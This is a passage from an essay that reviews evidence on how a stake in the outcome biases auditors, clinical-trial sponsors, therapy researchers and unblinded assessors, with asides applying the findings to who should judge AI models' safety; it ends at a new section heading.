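A field experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in India, gives the best evidence on what happens when a regulator changes the stake. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years. Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants likely to pollute heavily to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

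The system already had several of the usual safeguards against conflicts of interest. Members of an audit team needed relevant degrees, and the team had to renew its certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

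The researchers randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system. The other 240 kept the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom the plant had to accept. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the real cost of the work. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings. They came unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

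Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of the plants under the old system. For particulates (soot and dust), the old auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59% of them above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with only 19% of the back-check readings. Many auditors seem to have simply written down a number that would pass without attracting attention.

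The table below covers all pollutants. The last row is calculated from the others, and it is a minimum because the calculation assumes that auditors never reported a violation where there was none.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| False reports of compliance, as a share of all readings | 28.8% | 5.4% |
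| Share of violations that auditors reported as compliant | at least 65% | at least 14% |

The new system thus cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old one, auditors missed or hid about two in three violations, a higher share than the 42% of dangers the insider missed in the threshold model with a tilt of 0.8.

#### The same firms under both systems

The researchers could check whether better auditors had simply signed up for the new system, because some firms worked under both systems at once (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second). The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new system, slightly more than the 15-point difference across all firms. The firms evidently knew how to report a violation and did so when the arrangement rewarded it, which points to incentives rather than the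 auditors' character.

When Duflo and colleagues compared each auditor's reading directly with the back-check, underreporting within the same firms fell by about half, but they could not rule out chance (p = .12). This estimate is much less precise than those from the audit reports because the back-checks covered far fewer readings.

#### Which part did the work

The experiment can't separate the effects of the reform's four parts, because every plant in the new system got all four. Random assignment and central payment removed the auditor's reason to please the plant, while the back-checks and bonuses gave the auditor a new stake in being accurate. The higher fee also paid for measurements that some auditors had been skipping. In the threshold model, the reform probably lowered the auditors' alarm threshold and raised their sensitivity, so the 80% doesn't measure the effect of the old stake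 alone.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If a plant can still choose its auditor, the auditor benefits from a reputation for leniency even when a central fund pays the fee. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and also take a bribe.

Two comparisons provide weak evidence about the effects of individual parts of the new system. The pollution levels that auditors reported under it rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. Audit firms that had recently been back-checked at one plant also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they now thought those reports might be checked too. Neither comparison was randomised, so other changes could explain the results.

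#### Pollution, and what happened afterwards

About six months after the last audits, the researchers took their own pollution readings at the plants. Plants under the new system were emitting 0.21 standard deviations less than those under the old system. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference, which fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings. They think the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants had long records of violations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

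The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution but mostly stayed above the limit, while plants slightly above it hardly changed. The regulator's penalties explain this fairly well, since accurate audits reduced pollution where the regulator was prepared to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%.

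On 23 January 2015, after the experiment, the regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking of auditors across the state, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study. 3ie gives no later measurements of accuracy, so its account doesn't show whether the rules kept auditors honest over the following decade. Its summary of the new guidelines also doesn't mention central payment or bonuses, so the regulator may not have adopted the full package. Duflo and colleagues warned that results might weaken over time, for example if the people double-checking the auditors began to collude with them.

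### From coin jars and chimneys to rare catastrophes

The laboratory experiments show that a stake can bias people's judgement even when it is tiny and they acquired it minutes earlier. They don't show that a stake of several million dollars in shares, held for years, would produce a far larger bias, since changing the pay in the E-Settle negotiations had no detectable effect on private opinions. Unlike the participants, real professionals may also face lawsuits or lose their licences. These studies are better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size inside an AI company.

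These experiments also don't test the main argument for having builders judge safety, which is that their extra knowledge would make up for their bias. Both sides in each experiment had the same information, which was necessary to isolate the effect of the stake. The Gujarat experiment compared auditors only with other auditors, not with the engineers who ran the plants.

The Gujarat reform had two further advantages that a judge of catastrophic risk would lack. A second team could repeat the measurement ten days later, and violations were common. With 44% of readings over the limit, back-checks would soon expose a lenient auditor.

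Suppose instead that one AI system in 1,000 would cause a catastrophe, and that back-checks were always correct. An auditor who called every system safe would be right 999 times in 1,000. A careful auditor who caught the dangerous system but raised a false alarm on 1% of the safe ones would be wrong about ten times in 1,000. A bonus for matching the back-checks, like the one in Gujarat, would therefore go to the auditor who never raised an alarm. Any scheme that pays for accuracy about rare dangers would have to penalise a miss far more heavily than a false alarm, and decades might pass before a miss occurred.

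Some parts of an AI evaluation can be checked by repeating them, as a chimney reading can. A second team could rerun the research tasks on which Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 and see whether the score is similar. Random checks like this would make it risky to invent or select results. But a rerun could not establish whether a score of 0.613 means the model is safe to release. That depends on interpretation, and the forensic experts were most biased on the tool that left the most to interpretation.

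## Clinical trials compared by who paid for them or invented the treatment

Experiments can show that a stake in the outcome biases judgement, but most last an afternoon, while medicine has decades of records from clinical trials. Companies, governments and universities have all paid for trials of the same kinds of treatment, and often of the same treatment, so researchers can sort the published results by who paid and see whether a product does better when its maker pays.

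Companies choose which trials to fund, so the trials they sponsor may report better results simply because companies back better products. Only some of the comparisons below can distinguish this from bias. Most of the evidence also concerns whether treatments work, so it is only a rough guide to whether trials understate harms.

### Industry trials and the rest

The broadest comparison is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. It covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Industry studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 17% to 37%), so if 50 of 100 non-industry studies found that a product worked, about 64 of 100 industry studies would. Industry studies were also 34% more likely to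 reach a favourable overall conclusion.

Results on harms matter most for safety, but only four papers had compared them between sponsors' studies and other studies. The pooled ratio was 1.37, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsors' studies could be far more reassuring about side effects than other studies, or somewhat less reassuring.

The reviewers also checked whether industry studies were badly run. Standard checklists cover such things as how researchers randomised patients, how many dropped out and whether the researchers reported every outcome they had planned to. Industry studies did no worse on any of these points. They did better on blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who got which treatment. Lexchin, Bero and colleagues (2003), in *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, had already found the same combination.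 None of the 13 studies they found that examined methods rated industry research as poorer, yet the odds of a result that favoured the sponsor were about four times as high in company-funded studies. (Fourfold odds would turn 50 favourable studies in 100 into 80.)

Anyone who checks only whether a company followed good procedure will therefore miss the bias. A developer's own staff will also miss it under IEEE's embedded form of checking.

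### Conclusions that run ahead of the data

Authors can report every number correctly and still recommend a drug more strongly than their results justify. Cochrane's reviewers found that results and conclusions agreed less often in industry-funded studies than in other studies (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers).

In *Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials*, Als-Nielsen, Chen and colleagues (2003) examined 370 randomised trials and recorded whether each trial's authors recommended the experimental drug as the treatment of choice. Authors did so in 16% of trials with non-profit funding, 35% with mixed funding and 51% with only for-profit funding.

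To check whether the companies' drugs had simply done better, the researchers adjusted for the size of each drug's effect, its side effects, the quality of the trial and several other factors. The odds of a recommendation were still 5.3 times as high with for-profit funding as with non-profit funding. The raw percentages give a ratio of about 5.5, so the drugs' performance explains almost none of the gap. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2.0 to 14.4, and it can't show whether company-funded authors were too generous or the others too cautious. But company-funded authors do seem to have needed less evidence to recommend a drug.

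### Whichever company pays

Rival makers of newer schizophrenia drugs have each paid for trials of their own product against a competitor's. These trials make the "better products" explanation easier to test, because two drugs can't each be better than the other.

Heres, Davis and colleagues, in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), took the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials, replaced the drugs' names with "drug A" and "drug B", and removed the doses. Two doctors who didn't know who had paid for the trials then rated which drug came out ahead. The sponsor's drug came out ahead in 27 of the 30, and trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which maker had paid. The doctors never disagreed about the winner, and the pattern was the same in the 21 abstracts that had passed peer review.

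The researchers then read the full reports to see how this could happen. The choice of doses was one likely explanation. Studies in the mid-1990s had suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses added side effects but no benefit. The drug's maker used 2 to 6 mg in some of its trials. Competitors consistently used more, and some allowed up to 12 mg. Olanzapine doses were sometimes too low, since several trials capped the drug at 15 mg and so excluded its most effective dose, 20 mg.

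Trials could favour the sponsor's drug in other ways too. Risperidone had been on sale for over five years when some newer drugs were compared with it, so a trial could enrol patients whom risperidone had already failed to help, and researchers seldom made clear whether they had excluded such patients. In two trials, a drug counted as equivalent to its rival if it achieved just over 60% of the rival's effect. Some authors described good results at length and mentioned bad ones only in a brief sentence at the end.

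Such choices can matter even when nobody falsifies anything. In AI testing, the choice of scaffold is much like the choice of dose, since it affects how capable a model appears. Heres and colleagues stressed that most of the problems were subtle, that they saw no attempt to mislead, and that they couldn't prove any particular choice had changed a result. The rating scale also had no option for a tie, so a trial that found two drugs about equal, with minor advantages for the sponsor's drug, counted as a win for the sponsor.

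One of their remedies is to ask the competitor to suggest the dose for its own drug. The competitor knows that drug in detail, and its stake gives it a reason to be careful.

### The same two drugs under different sponsors

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) systematically measures how a drug's reported efficacy varies with who funded the trial. Wyeth sold the antidepressant Effexor, and Eli Lilly sold Prozac. In trials comparing the two drugs, Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 that Wyeth alone had funded, but in only one of three with other funding.

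Oostrom collected 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics and compared each trial only with others that tested the same pair of treatments. A drug counted as sponsored if its maker or marketer had funded the trial, supplied the data or had ties to an author. When the antidepressant paroxetine was sponsored, for example, 47% of patients on the drug improved substantially, compared with 31% on a placebo. When it was not sponsored, the figures were 25% and 23%. The drug's apparent benefit over a placebo was therefore 14 percentage points larger in the sponsored trials.

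Across all pairs, sponsorship added 0.17 standard deviations to a drug's advantage over its comparator, about half the average reported advantage of 0.35. Sponsored drugs were also 28 percentage points more likely to rank first in their trial.

The result falls to 0.10 if large trials count for more than small ones. For antipsychotics alone it is 0.09, which is too close to zero to rule out chance, although the sample was small. That is a reason not to rely too heavily on the 27 wins out of 30 in the schizophrenia trials.

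The experiment on forensic experts didn't show how far each side was from a neutral judge, but one of these breakdowns helps with that question. The effect was 0.16 when Oostrom compared industry trials with trials that had no industry sponsor, and 0.25 when both sets of trials came from industry, often from companies with opposing interests. Two opposing biases should produce a larger gap than one bias measured against a neutral party, and they did. However, the two estimates come from different drugs, so their ratio doesn't mean much.

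#### Testing the innocent explanations

Oostrom found that companies fund more effective drugs and tend to test them against weaker competitors. Both patterns distort a simple comparison of industry trials with other trials. Comparing only trials that test the same pair of drugs removes these distortions.

The effect was still 0.15 in trials published after approval, so timing does not seem to fully explain it. Timing could matter because companies run more of the early trials, and a drug that does well in them by chance is more likely to be approved and then do worse in later trials. Sponsors also did not seem to choose favourable conditions. Differences in dose, length of trial, and patients' age, sex and severity of illness accounted for an estimated 4% of the effect, though the uncertainty interval reached 45%. Sponsors could also have chosen patients in ways nobody recorded, such as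 by how reliably they took their tablets.

#### Trials that nobody published

Most of the effect probably arose after the trials were over. Oostrom had results from 77 unpublished trials. Among sponsored drugs, a result one standard deviation better was about 15 percentage points more likely to be published. Among unsponsored drugs, the figure was 3 points, which could be due to chance.

How much this explains depends on how many other trials are missing. Oostrom's data included results for only 23% of the 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, so perhaps four trials took place for each one with known results.

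| Assumption about missing trials | Fall in the sponsorship effect |
|---|---|
| The known unpublished trials are the only ones | About 20% |
| Each known unpublished trial stands for four | About 50% |
| Four trials took place for every trial in the data, and all the missing ones resemble the known unpublished trials | About 90% |

Only the 20% figure comes entirely from trials whose results are known. To reach 90%, Oostrom had to count each unpublished trial 19 times. Oostrom concludes that publication bias explains most of the effect, which is plausible, but the margins of error are large.

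If that conclusion is right, it also explains why the quality checklists found so little. A collection of published trials can mislead even when every trial in it is honest and well run. The builder in the threshold model gained the same advantage by publishing only the best result.

There is also some evidence against widespread tampering. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani examined the main results of later-stage drug trials in ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public registry, in *Phacking in Clinical Trials and How Incentives Shape the Distribution of Results*. Overall, results just past the threshold for statistical significance were not unusually common, as they should have been if researchers often nudged failed trials into narrow successes.

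### Researchers who believe in their own therapy

The inventor of a talking therapy may have a reputation, students and a lifelong belief in the therapy, though usually no patent to protect. Psychologists call a researcher's belief that one therapy is superior "researcher allegiance". Therapists always know which therapy they are giving, so a trial can't hide this from them the way a drug trial can hide which pill is the placebo.

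Estimates of the effect have shrunk. Luborsky and colleagues reported in 1999 that allegiance explained 69% of the variation in results. Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues (2016) still quote that figure in calling allegiance a "wild card". Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013), in *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research*, combined 30 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many trials) and found an average correlation of 0.26 between allegiance and results. Squaring that correlation gives about 7% of the variation, a tenth of the earlier figure. They also found that the correlation differed depending on whether the reviewers themselves believed in allegiance bias, so people who study this bias may be subject to it too.

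Researchers might favour a therapy because it really is better. To test this, Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012), in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, looked only at treatments that seemed equally effective, which were different versions of trauma-focused therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder. If allegiance merely reflected quality, it should not have predicted the results of these 29 comparisons, but it explained 12% of the variation in them. That variation was small, but better treatments alone can't easily explain its link to allegiance.

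Part of the effect may come from testing a weak version of the rival therapy, which resembles giving a competitor's drug at the wrong dose. Munder, Gerger and colleagues (2011), in *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis*, studied 79 comparisons and found that researchers' allegiance to a therapy mattered more where a trial's methods were weak. Allegiance affected results partly through differences in how well thought out the competing treatments were.

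#### Perhaps inventors deliver it better

A therapy's inventor may train and supervise therapists more skilfully than anyone else. A good result in the inventor's trial would then be genuine even if the therapy itself is no better than its alternatives, but other clinics might not be able to repeat it.

In *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy*, Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues (2015) examined 240 trials that compared a therapy with a control, such as usual care or a waiting list. The odds ratio measuring the therapy's benefit was 1.31 times as large in trials where an author had invented the therapy or had trained or supervised the therapists. It was 2.39 times as large where an author had invented the therapy and also trained or supervised the therapists. Training or supervision by someone who hadn't invented the therapy gave no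 significant advantage, which suggests that close supervision alone doesn't produce the larger benefit.

On the other hand, the effect disappeared in trials where somebody checked that therapists were delivering the therapy as intended. Checking may have brought everyone's delivery up to the inventor's standard, which would fit the innocent explanation. Or researchers who check delivery may also be more careful to avoid bias in other ways. The confidence intervals for checked and unchecked trials overlap, so the difference may also be due to chance. The effect was also inconsistent, favouring allegiant researchers in 18 of the 30 meta-analyses that supplied the trials and going the other way in 12.

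*Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* describes a better trial design, in which supporters of each therapy plan and supervise their own half of the trial. Enthusiasts then deliver both therapies, so any remaining difference in results is more likely to reflect the therapies themselves.

### Developers who evaluate their own programmes

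The estimated difference between developers' own studies and independent ones is larger for school programmes. Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, compared evaluations of the same programme using data from the What Works Clearinghouse, the US Department of Education's collection of reviewed education research. Evaluations that the programme's developer had conducted or paid for found effects 1.7 times as large, on average, as independent ones. If an independent team found that a reading course raised scores by 3 points, the developer's own study would typically find a gain of about 5.

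Comparing evaluations of the same programme answers the objection that developers who commission studies have better programmes. The full paper, *Average effect sizes in developer-commissioned and independent evaluations*, contains further evidence that these programmes weren't simply more effective. The researchers also found some signs that developers withhold disappointing results. A developer can decide not to release a report, whereas a government or foundation that funds an independent study expects one whatever the outcome.

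The choice of test may also matter. In a separate analysis of Clearinghouse data, Wolf found larger effects on tests designed by people with a potential stake in the programme than on independent tests. Differences in how faithfully schools delivered the programmes didn't explain this. The two kinds of test seemed to measure largely different things, so pupils may have learned what the developer's test covered without learning much of what schools wanted them to know.

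Research on crime prevention shows the same pattern. Across 300 randomised trials of programmes to stop individuals offending, effects were consistently larger where the evaluators had a lot of influence over how the programme ran. Criminologists have long argued about why. The "cynical" view is that developers skew the analysis, and the "high fidelity" view is that they make sure people run the programme properly.

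Restorative justice, in which offenders meet their victims, is an exception. Eight trials analysed by independent researchers showed more benefit than four analysed by the programme's own developers. The developers argued that outsiders should therefore face the same scrutiny as insiders, since an evaluator can win attention by debunking a popular programme. That is a fair point, but the two sets of trials took place in different countries, so the comparison is weak evidence of who was biased.

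The high fidelity view, that better delivery explains the better results, is hardest to dismiss for programmes that depend on skilled people. A 20 mg tablet contains 20 mg whoever pays for the trial, so better delivery can't easily explain the results with antidepressants. But the quality of a lesson or therapy session depends on who gives it, and comparing studies of the same programme doesn't remove that difference. Separating good delivery from generous scoring would require two judgements of the same session or patient, one of them by a blinded assessor.

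### Before and after registration

If sponsors gain mostly by choosing what to report, making them commit in advance should help. Researchers register a trial by entering its design and main outcome in a public database, ideally before they enrol the first patient. An influential group of medical journals made this a condition of publication in 2005. Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect was 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 in later ones. It was close to zero in the small share of trials that were registered. A 2007 US law also required researchers to report results, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

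Registration can also stop researchers from reporting whichever outcome looks best within a single trial. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, studied 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all with funding from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

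Unpublished trials can't explain much of this fall, because researchers publish nearly all of the NHLBI's large trials. A more likely reason is that researchers could no longer choose their main outcome after seeing the results. In 12 of the 25 later trials, they found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If they could have presented that measure as the main outcome, about half of the later trials would have looked successful, much as before.

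At least 23 of the 25 later trials still had some industry funding or free medicines, and hardly any showed a benefit. If registration did cause the change, it did so without removing anyone's stake or expertise. An AI developer could make a similar commitment by publishing its tests and pass marks before running the tests. This wouldn't have prevented Anthropic from reinterpreting Opus 4.6's borderline score, but it would have let outsiders see exactly what had changed.

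The evidence that registration caused the drop from 57% to 8% is weaker than the size of the drop suggests. The registration requirement began for all the trials at the same time, so anything else that changed around 2000 could be responsible. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help. The NHLBI had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of its large trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out one other explanation, that later trials tested treatments against more effective alternatives, because about 60% of trials in both periods used a placebo.

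The share of trials showing a benefit fell just as steeply among those that mainly counted events such as deaths, strokes and heart attacks. Of these, 7 of the 14 early trials showed a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones. This is evidence against another possible explanation for the fall, which is that the later trials measured outcomes that were harder to improve. Many of the early trials measured things like blood pressure or the width of an artery, which are easier to improve than survival.

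Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, two of them as early as 1991. Their researchers registered them before publication, but in many cases probably long after planning them. Registration could still have restricted which results the researchers emphasised, but it can't have influenced the original design of trials that began before the registry existed.

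## The same patients judged by involved and by independent assessors

If two people score the same patients and only one knows who received the new treatment, researchers can tell skilful delivery of the treatment from generous scoring. Skilful delivery raises both sets of scores, so an extra benefit that only the informed assessor reports probably comes from the scoring.

Comparisons between whole trials are harder to interpret, because trials with blinded assessors tend to be better run in other ways. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) examined 1,153 trials. Those with blinded assessors had three times the odds of proper allocation concealment, which prevents anyone from steering a patient into one group, and twice the odds of complete outcome data.

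Blinding is also useful because it lets assessors keep both their stake and their expertise. A blinded surgeon who badly wants an operation to work can still read an X-ray, but can't tell which reading would make the operation look better.

### Trials that scored their patients twice

A group led by the Danish physician Asbjørn Hróbjartsson searched for trials that used both involved and independent assessors. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) pooled 21 trials with yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a wound had healed. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013) covered ratings such as the severity of Parkinson's disease. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues,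 2014) covered how long patients went before an event such as a relapse. Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues later updated the first two reviews in *Empirical Evidence of Observer Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*.

| Outcome | Trials pooled | Average exaggeration by unblinded assessors | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no (2012) | 21 | 36% of the odds ratio | 4% to 57% |
| Rating scale (2013) | 16 | 68% of the effect size | 14% to 230% |
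| Time to an event, usual comparisons only (2014) | 7 | 27% of the hazard ratio | 7% to 43% |
| Yes or no and rating scales, updated | 43 | 29% of the odds ratio | 8% to 45% |

The percentages measure different things, so 68% is not necessarily a larger bias than 36%. Suppose standard care fails in 50 of 100 patients, and blinded assessors find an odds ratio of 0.75 for the new treatment, which means it fails in 43 of 100. The average exaggeration of 36% would lower the odds ratio to 0.48. The new treatment would then seem to fail in only 32 of 100, an improvement of 18 patients instead of 7.

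On rating scales, the unblinded assessors added 0.23 standard deviations to an average benefit of 0.34, inflating it by 68%. The same 0.23 would inflate a large benefit of 0.8 by 29% and a small one of 0.2 by 115%, so the exaggeration is greatest for weak treatments, relative to their real effect.

#### Where the errors fell

In the 2012 review, unblinded assessors recorded fewer treatment failures than blinded assessors did, 18% fewer among patients on the standard treatment and 35% fewer among patients on the new one. In the threshold model, the unblinded assessors required more evidence before calling anything a failure, and even more when the patient was on the new treatment.

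Overlooked failures distort the comparison only if the assessors overlook a larger share in one group than in the other. If they had overlooked 18% in both groups, the ratio of failures between the groups would have stayed the same. Because they overlooked a larger share in one group, the ratio came out about 21% too low, which is close to the 22% exaggeration of the relative risk that Hróbjartsson and colleagues calculated trial by trial.

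It took very few errors to bias a trial's results. Reclassifying 3% of the patients would have removed the bias from a typical trial, and in one multiple sclerosis trial, reclassifying two of the 140 patients would have been enough. The involved and independent assessors disagreed about far more patients than that (typically 22%), but most of their disagreements cancelled out. A high rate of agreement between a company's graders and outside graders would therefore be weak evidence that the company's graders were unbiased.

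The trial with the largest bias in the 2013 review compared a new wrinkle filler with collagen, using a scale on which observers normally agree closely. Three blinded investigators, working from photographs, found that the new filler outperformed collagen by 0.47 standard deviations. The doctors who had injected the fillers examined the patients in person and found an advantage of 1.57 standard deviations.

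#### How clean the comparison is

In some trials, as in the wrinkle trial, the two assessors used different procedures, and a face looks different in a photograph. This is the main weakness of these reviews. In the six rating-scale trials where both assessors used the same procedure, the bias was only 0.09 standard deviations, which could be chance. In the ten where the procedures differed, it was 0.30. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found no clear sign that such differences explained their result, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Still, some of the 68% may come from the differences in procedure. Only one of the 16 trials was free of all the problems the researchers had listed in advance. Its estimate of 0.22 matched the average but was too imprecise to be conclusive.

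Knowing which treatment a patient received is also different from having a stake in it. Raters who hadn't seen the results scored how deeply each unblinded assessor was involved in the trial, as a rough guide to how much that person wanted the new treatment to succeed. Greater involvement was not associated with greater bias in the 2012 review, the 2013 review or the update, which makes it hard to use these figures to measure the effect of a stake. The measure was crude and the trials were few, so the reviews could have missed a real link, and Salazar and colleagues found a larger exaggeration in industry-funded trials (43%). But the evidence that knowing the treatment biases scoring is much stronger than the evidence that the bias grows with the stake.

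Four trials in the 2014 review suggest that assessors' expectations are a separate cause of bias. The trials compared a pill with an intravenous version of the same drug for a viral eye infection. Unblinded assessors favoured the older intravenous treatment, making the pill's hazard ratio look about 33% worse, though the confidence interval just includes no bias. Perhaps they expected a pill to be weaker. The 27% in the table excludes these four trials. With all eleven trials included, the exaggeration shrinks to 12% and could be due to chance.

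### A large study that found no difference

The MetaBLIND study by Moustgaard and colleagues is the strongest evidence against the view that unblinded assessors favour the treatment. It compared blinded and unblinded trials of similar treatments within each of 142 meta-analyses. For assessors of subjective outcomes, the ratio of odds ratios was 1.01 (95% interval 0.86 to 1.18), where 1 means no difference and a lower value means that unblinded trials gave more favourable results. For the most subjective outcomes, where bias should be largest, the estimate was 1.10, so unblinded trials gave slightly less favourable results, if anything.

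Hróbjartsson was also the senior author of this study. The team wrote that the result surprised them, and they could not say whether blinding matters less than people think or whether their method had missed the effect.

The two bodies of evidence conflict less than their averages suggest. MetaBLIND's interval includes exaggerations of up to 14%, and the updated same-patient review's interval includes exaggerations as small as 8%. An average bias of around 10% would be consistent with both.

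Comparisons between trials might also hide a bias. Unblinded trials often have a broad mix of patients and little control over whether they take their medicine, so the treatment may really work less well in them. Some trials that count as blinded weren't, because patients or staff guessed the treatment, and some reports are too vague to classify correctly. Both problems pull the estimate towards no difference. But poor methods elsewhere in a trial would usually exaggerate the bias, so confounding isn't an obvious reason to prefer the larger figure.

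Trials in which both kinds of assessor score the same patients differ from other trials in ways that may affect how much bias they find. Two-thirds of the 21 trials in the 2012 review tested surgery or another procedure, whereas 65% of MetaBLIND's trials tested drugs. Salazar and colleagues found more bias in trials of treatments other than drugs. Researchers may also add a second assessor because they already distrust the first. However, the four rating-scale trials that set out to study observer bias found less of it than the others did.

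According to *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, four earlier comparisons between trials found a negligible average difference, but they had analysed subjective and objective outcomes together. Recording a death takes little judgement, so including deaths dilutes any bias in the other outcomes.

Later reviews haven't settled the matter. *The impact of blinding on trial results* combined a larger set of comparisons between trials and did find signs that unblinded assessment inflates benefits. It rated the certainty of that evidence as low, and the certainty of the same-patient comparisons for yes-or-no outcomes as moderate. *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* concluded that a lack of blinding can bias subjective outcomes, but that the direction and size of the bias are unpredictable. If so, an average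 near zero could hide large biases in individual trials. In the 2012 review, the ratio of odds ratios ranged from 0.02 to 14.4.

### Tumour scans and heart attacks

Cancer trials provide hundreds of examples of the same patients being assessed twice. In many of these trials, the local doctors who judge from scans whether a tumour has grown also know which patients are on the new drug. Regulators therefore recommend that a central panel, blinded to the treatment, read the scans again.

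*Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* (Funada, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compared local doctors' assessments with those of a central panel in 114 reports, 93% of them on industry-funded trials. For progression-free survival, the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies, the local doctors' hazard ratios were 5% more favourable than the panel's (2% to 9%). If the panel found a hazard ratio of 0.70, the local doctors would typically find about 0.67. The share of patients whose tumours shrank did not differ on average between the two sets of assessments.

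This bias is much smaller than the 27% to 68% in the Hróbjartsson reviews, probably partly because oncologists use standard criteria that specify how to measure a tumour and how much growth counts. The forensic experts in the randomised experiment were also less biased when they used the more structured of their two tools. Local doctors may also take more care when they expect a panel to check their readings, as the auditors in Gujarat apparently did once the back-checks began.

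The 5% may understate the disagreement between the two readings. Among trials that seemed to have both readings, only 62% reported both for progression-free survival and 54% for tumour shrinkage. Funada and colleagues sent 121 emails asking for details, received 15 replies and got usable data from one. If sponsors tended to leave out one reading when the two disagreed, the published pairs would look more alike than the full set. It was also unclear in 37% of the reports whether the central panel was blinded.

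A local doctor's judgment can also limit which scans a central panel sees. When the doctor declares that a tumour has grown, the patient often changes treatment and the trial's scans may stop. If they do, the panel lacks the later scans that might have shown whether the doctor was right.

#### Committees that re-judge events

In heart trials, a committee often reviews reported heart attacks and strokes and decides which were genuine, a process called central adjudication. Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite an analysis of ten large cardiovascular trials in which blinded adjudication had little impact on the results. If the local doctors are also blinded, or make the same mistakes in both groups, the committee has little bias to remove.

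An adjudication committee is often a weaker check than a second scoring of every patient. Hróbjartsson and colleagues left such committees out of their review because the members often know the first verdict or see only the events that somebody reported. A committee that sees only reported events can reject false alarms, but it can't find a heart attack that the clinic never recorded. It therefore can't correct the kind of error that people with a stake in the drug's success are most likely to make.

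Scoring errors that are equally common in both groups can make a harmful drug look safer than it is. Suppose a drug doubles the rate of heart attacks from 1% to 2%, and doctors wrongly record a heart attack in a further 2% of patients in each group. The trial then shows rates of 4% and 3%, so the doubled risk looks like an increase of a third. Such errors also make a useful drug look less effective, but a sponsor worried about a safety result could benefit from them even if no assessor was biased.

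*Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compares side effects across trials. Blinding the assessors made no difference on average in 858 trials, even for subjective harms. Blinding the doctors and nurses who gave the treatment did seem to matter, as the odds ratio for harm was about a third lower when they knew who was on the drug. The trials may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that harms are missed before the scoring stage, for example when a nurse doesn't write down a dizzy spell.

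### Rofecoxib: deaths that nobody had to interpret

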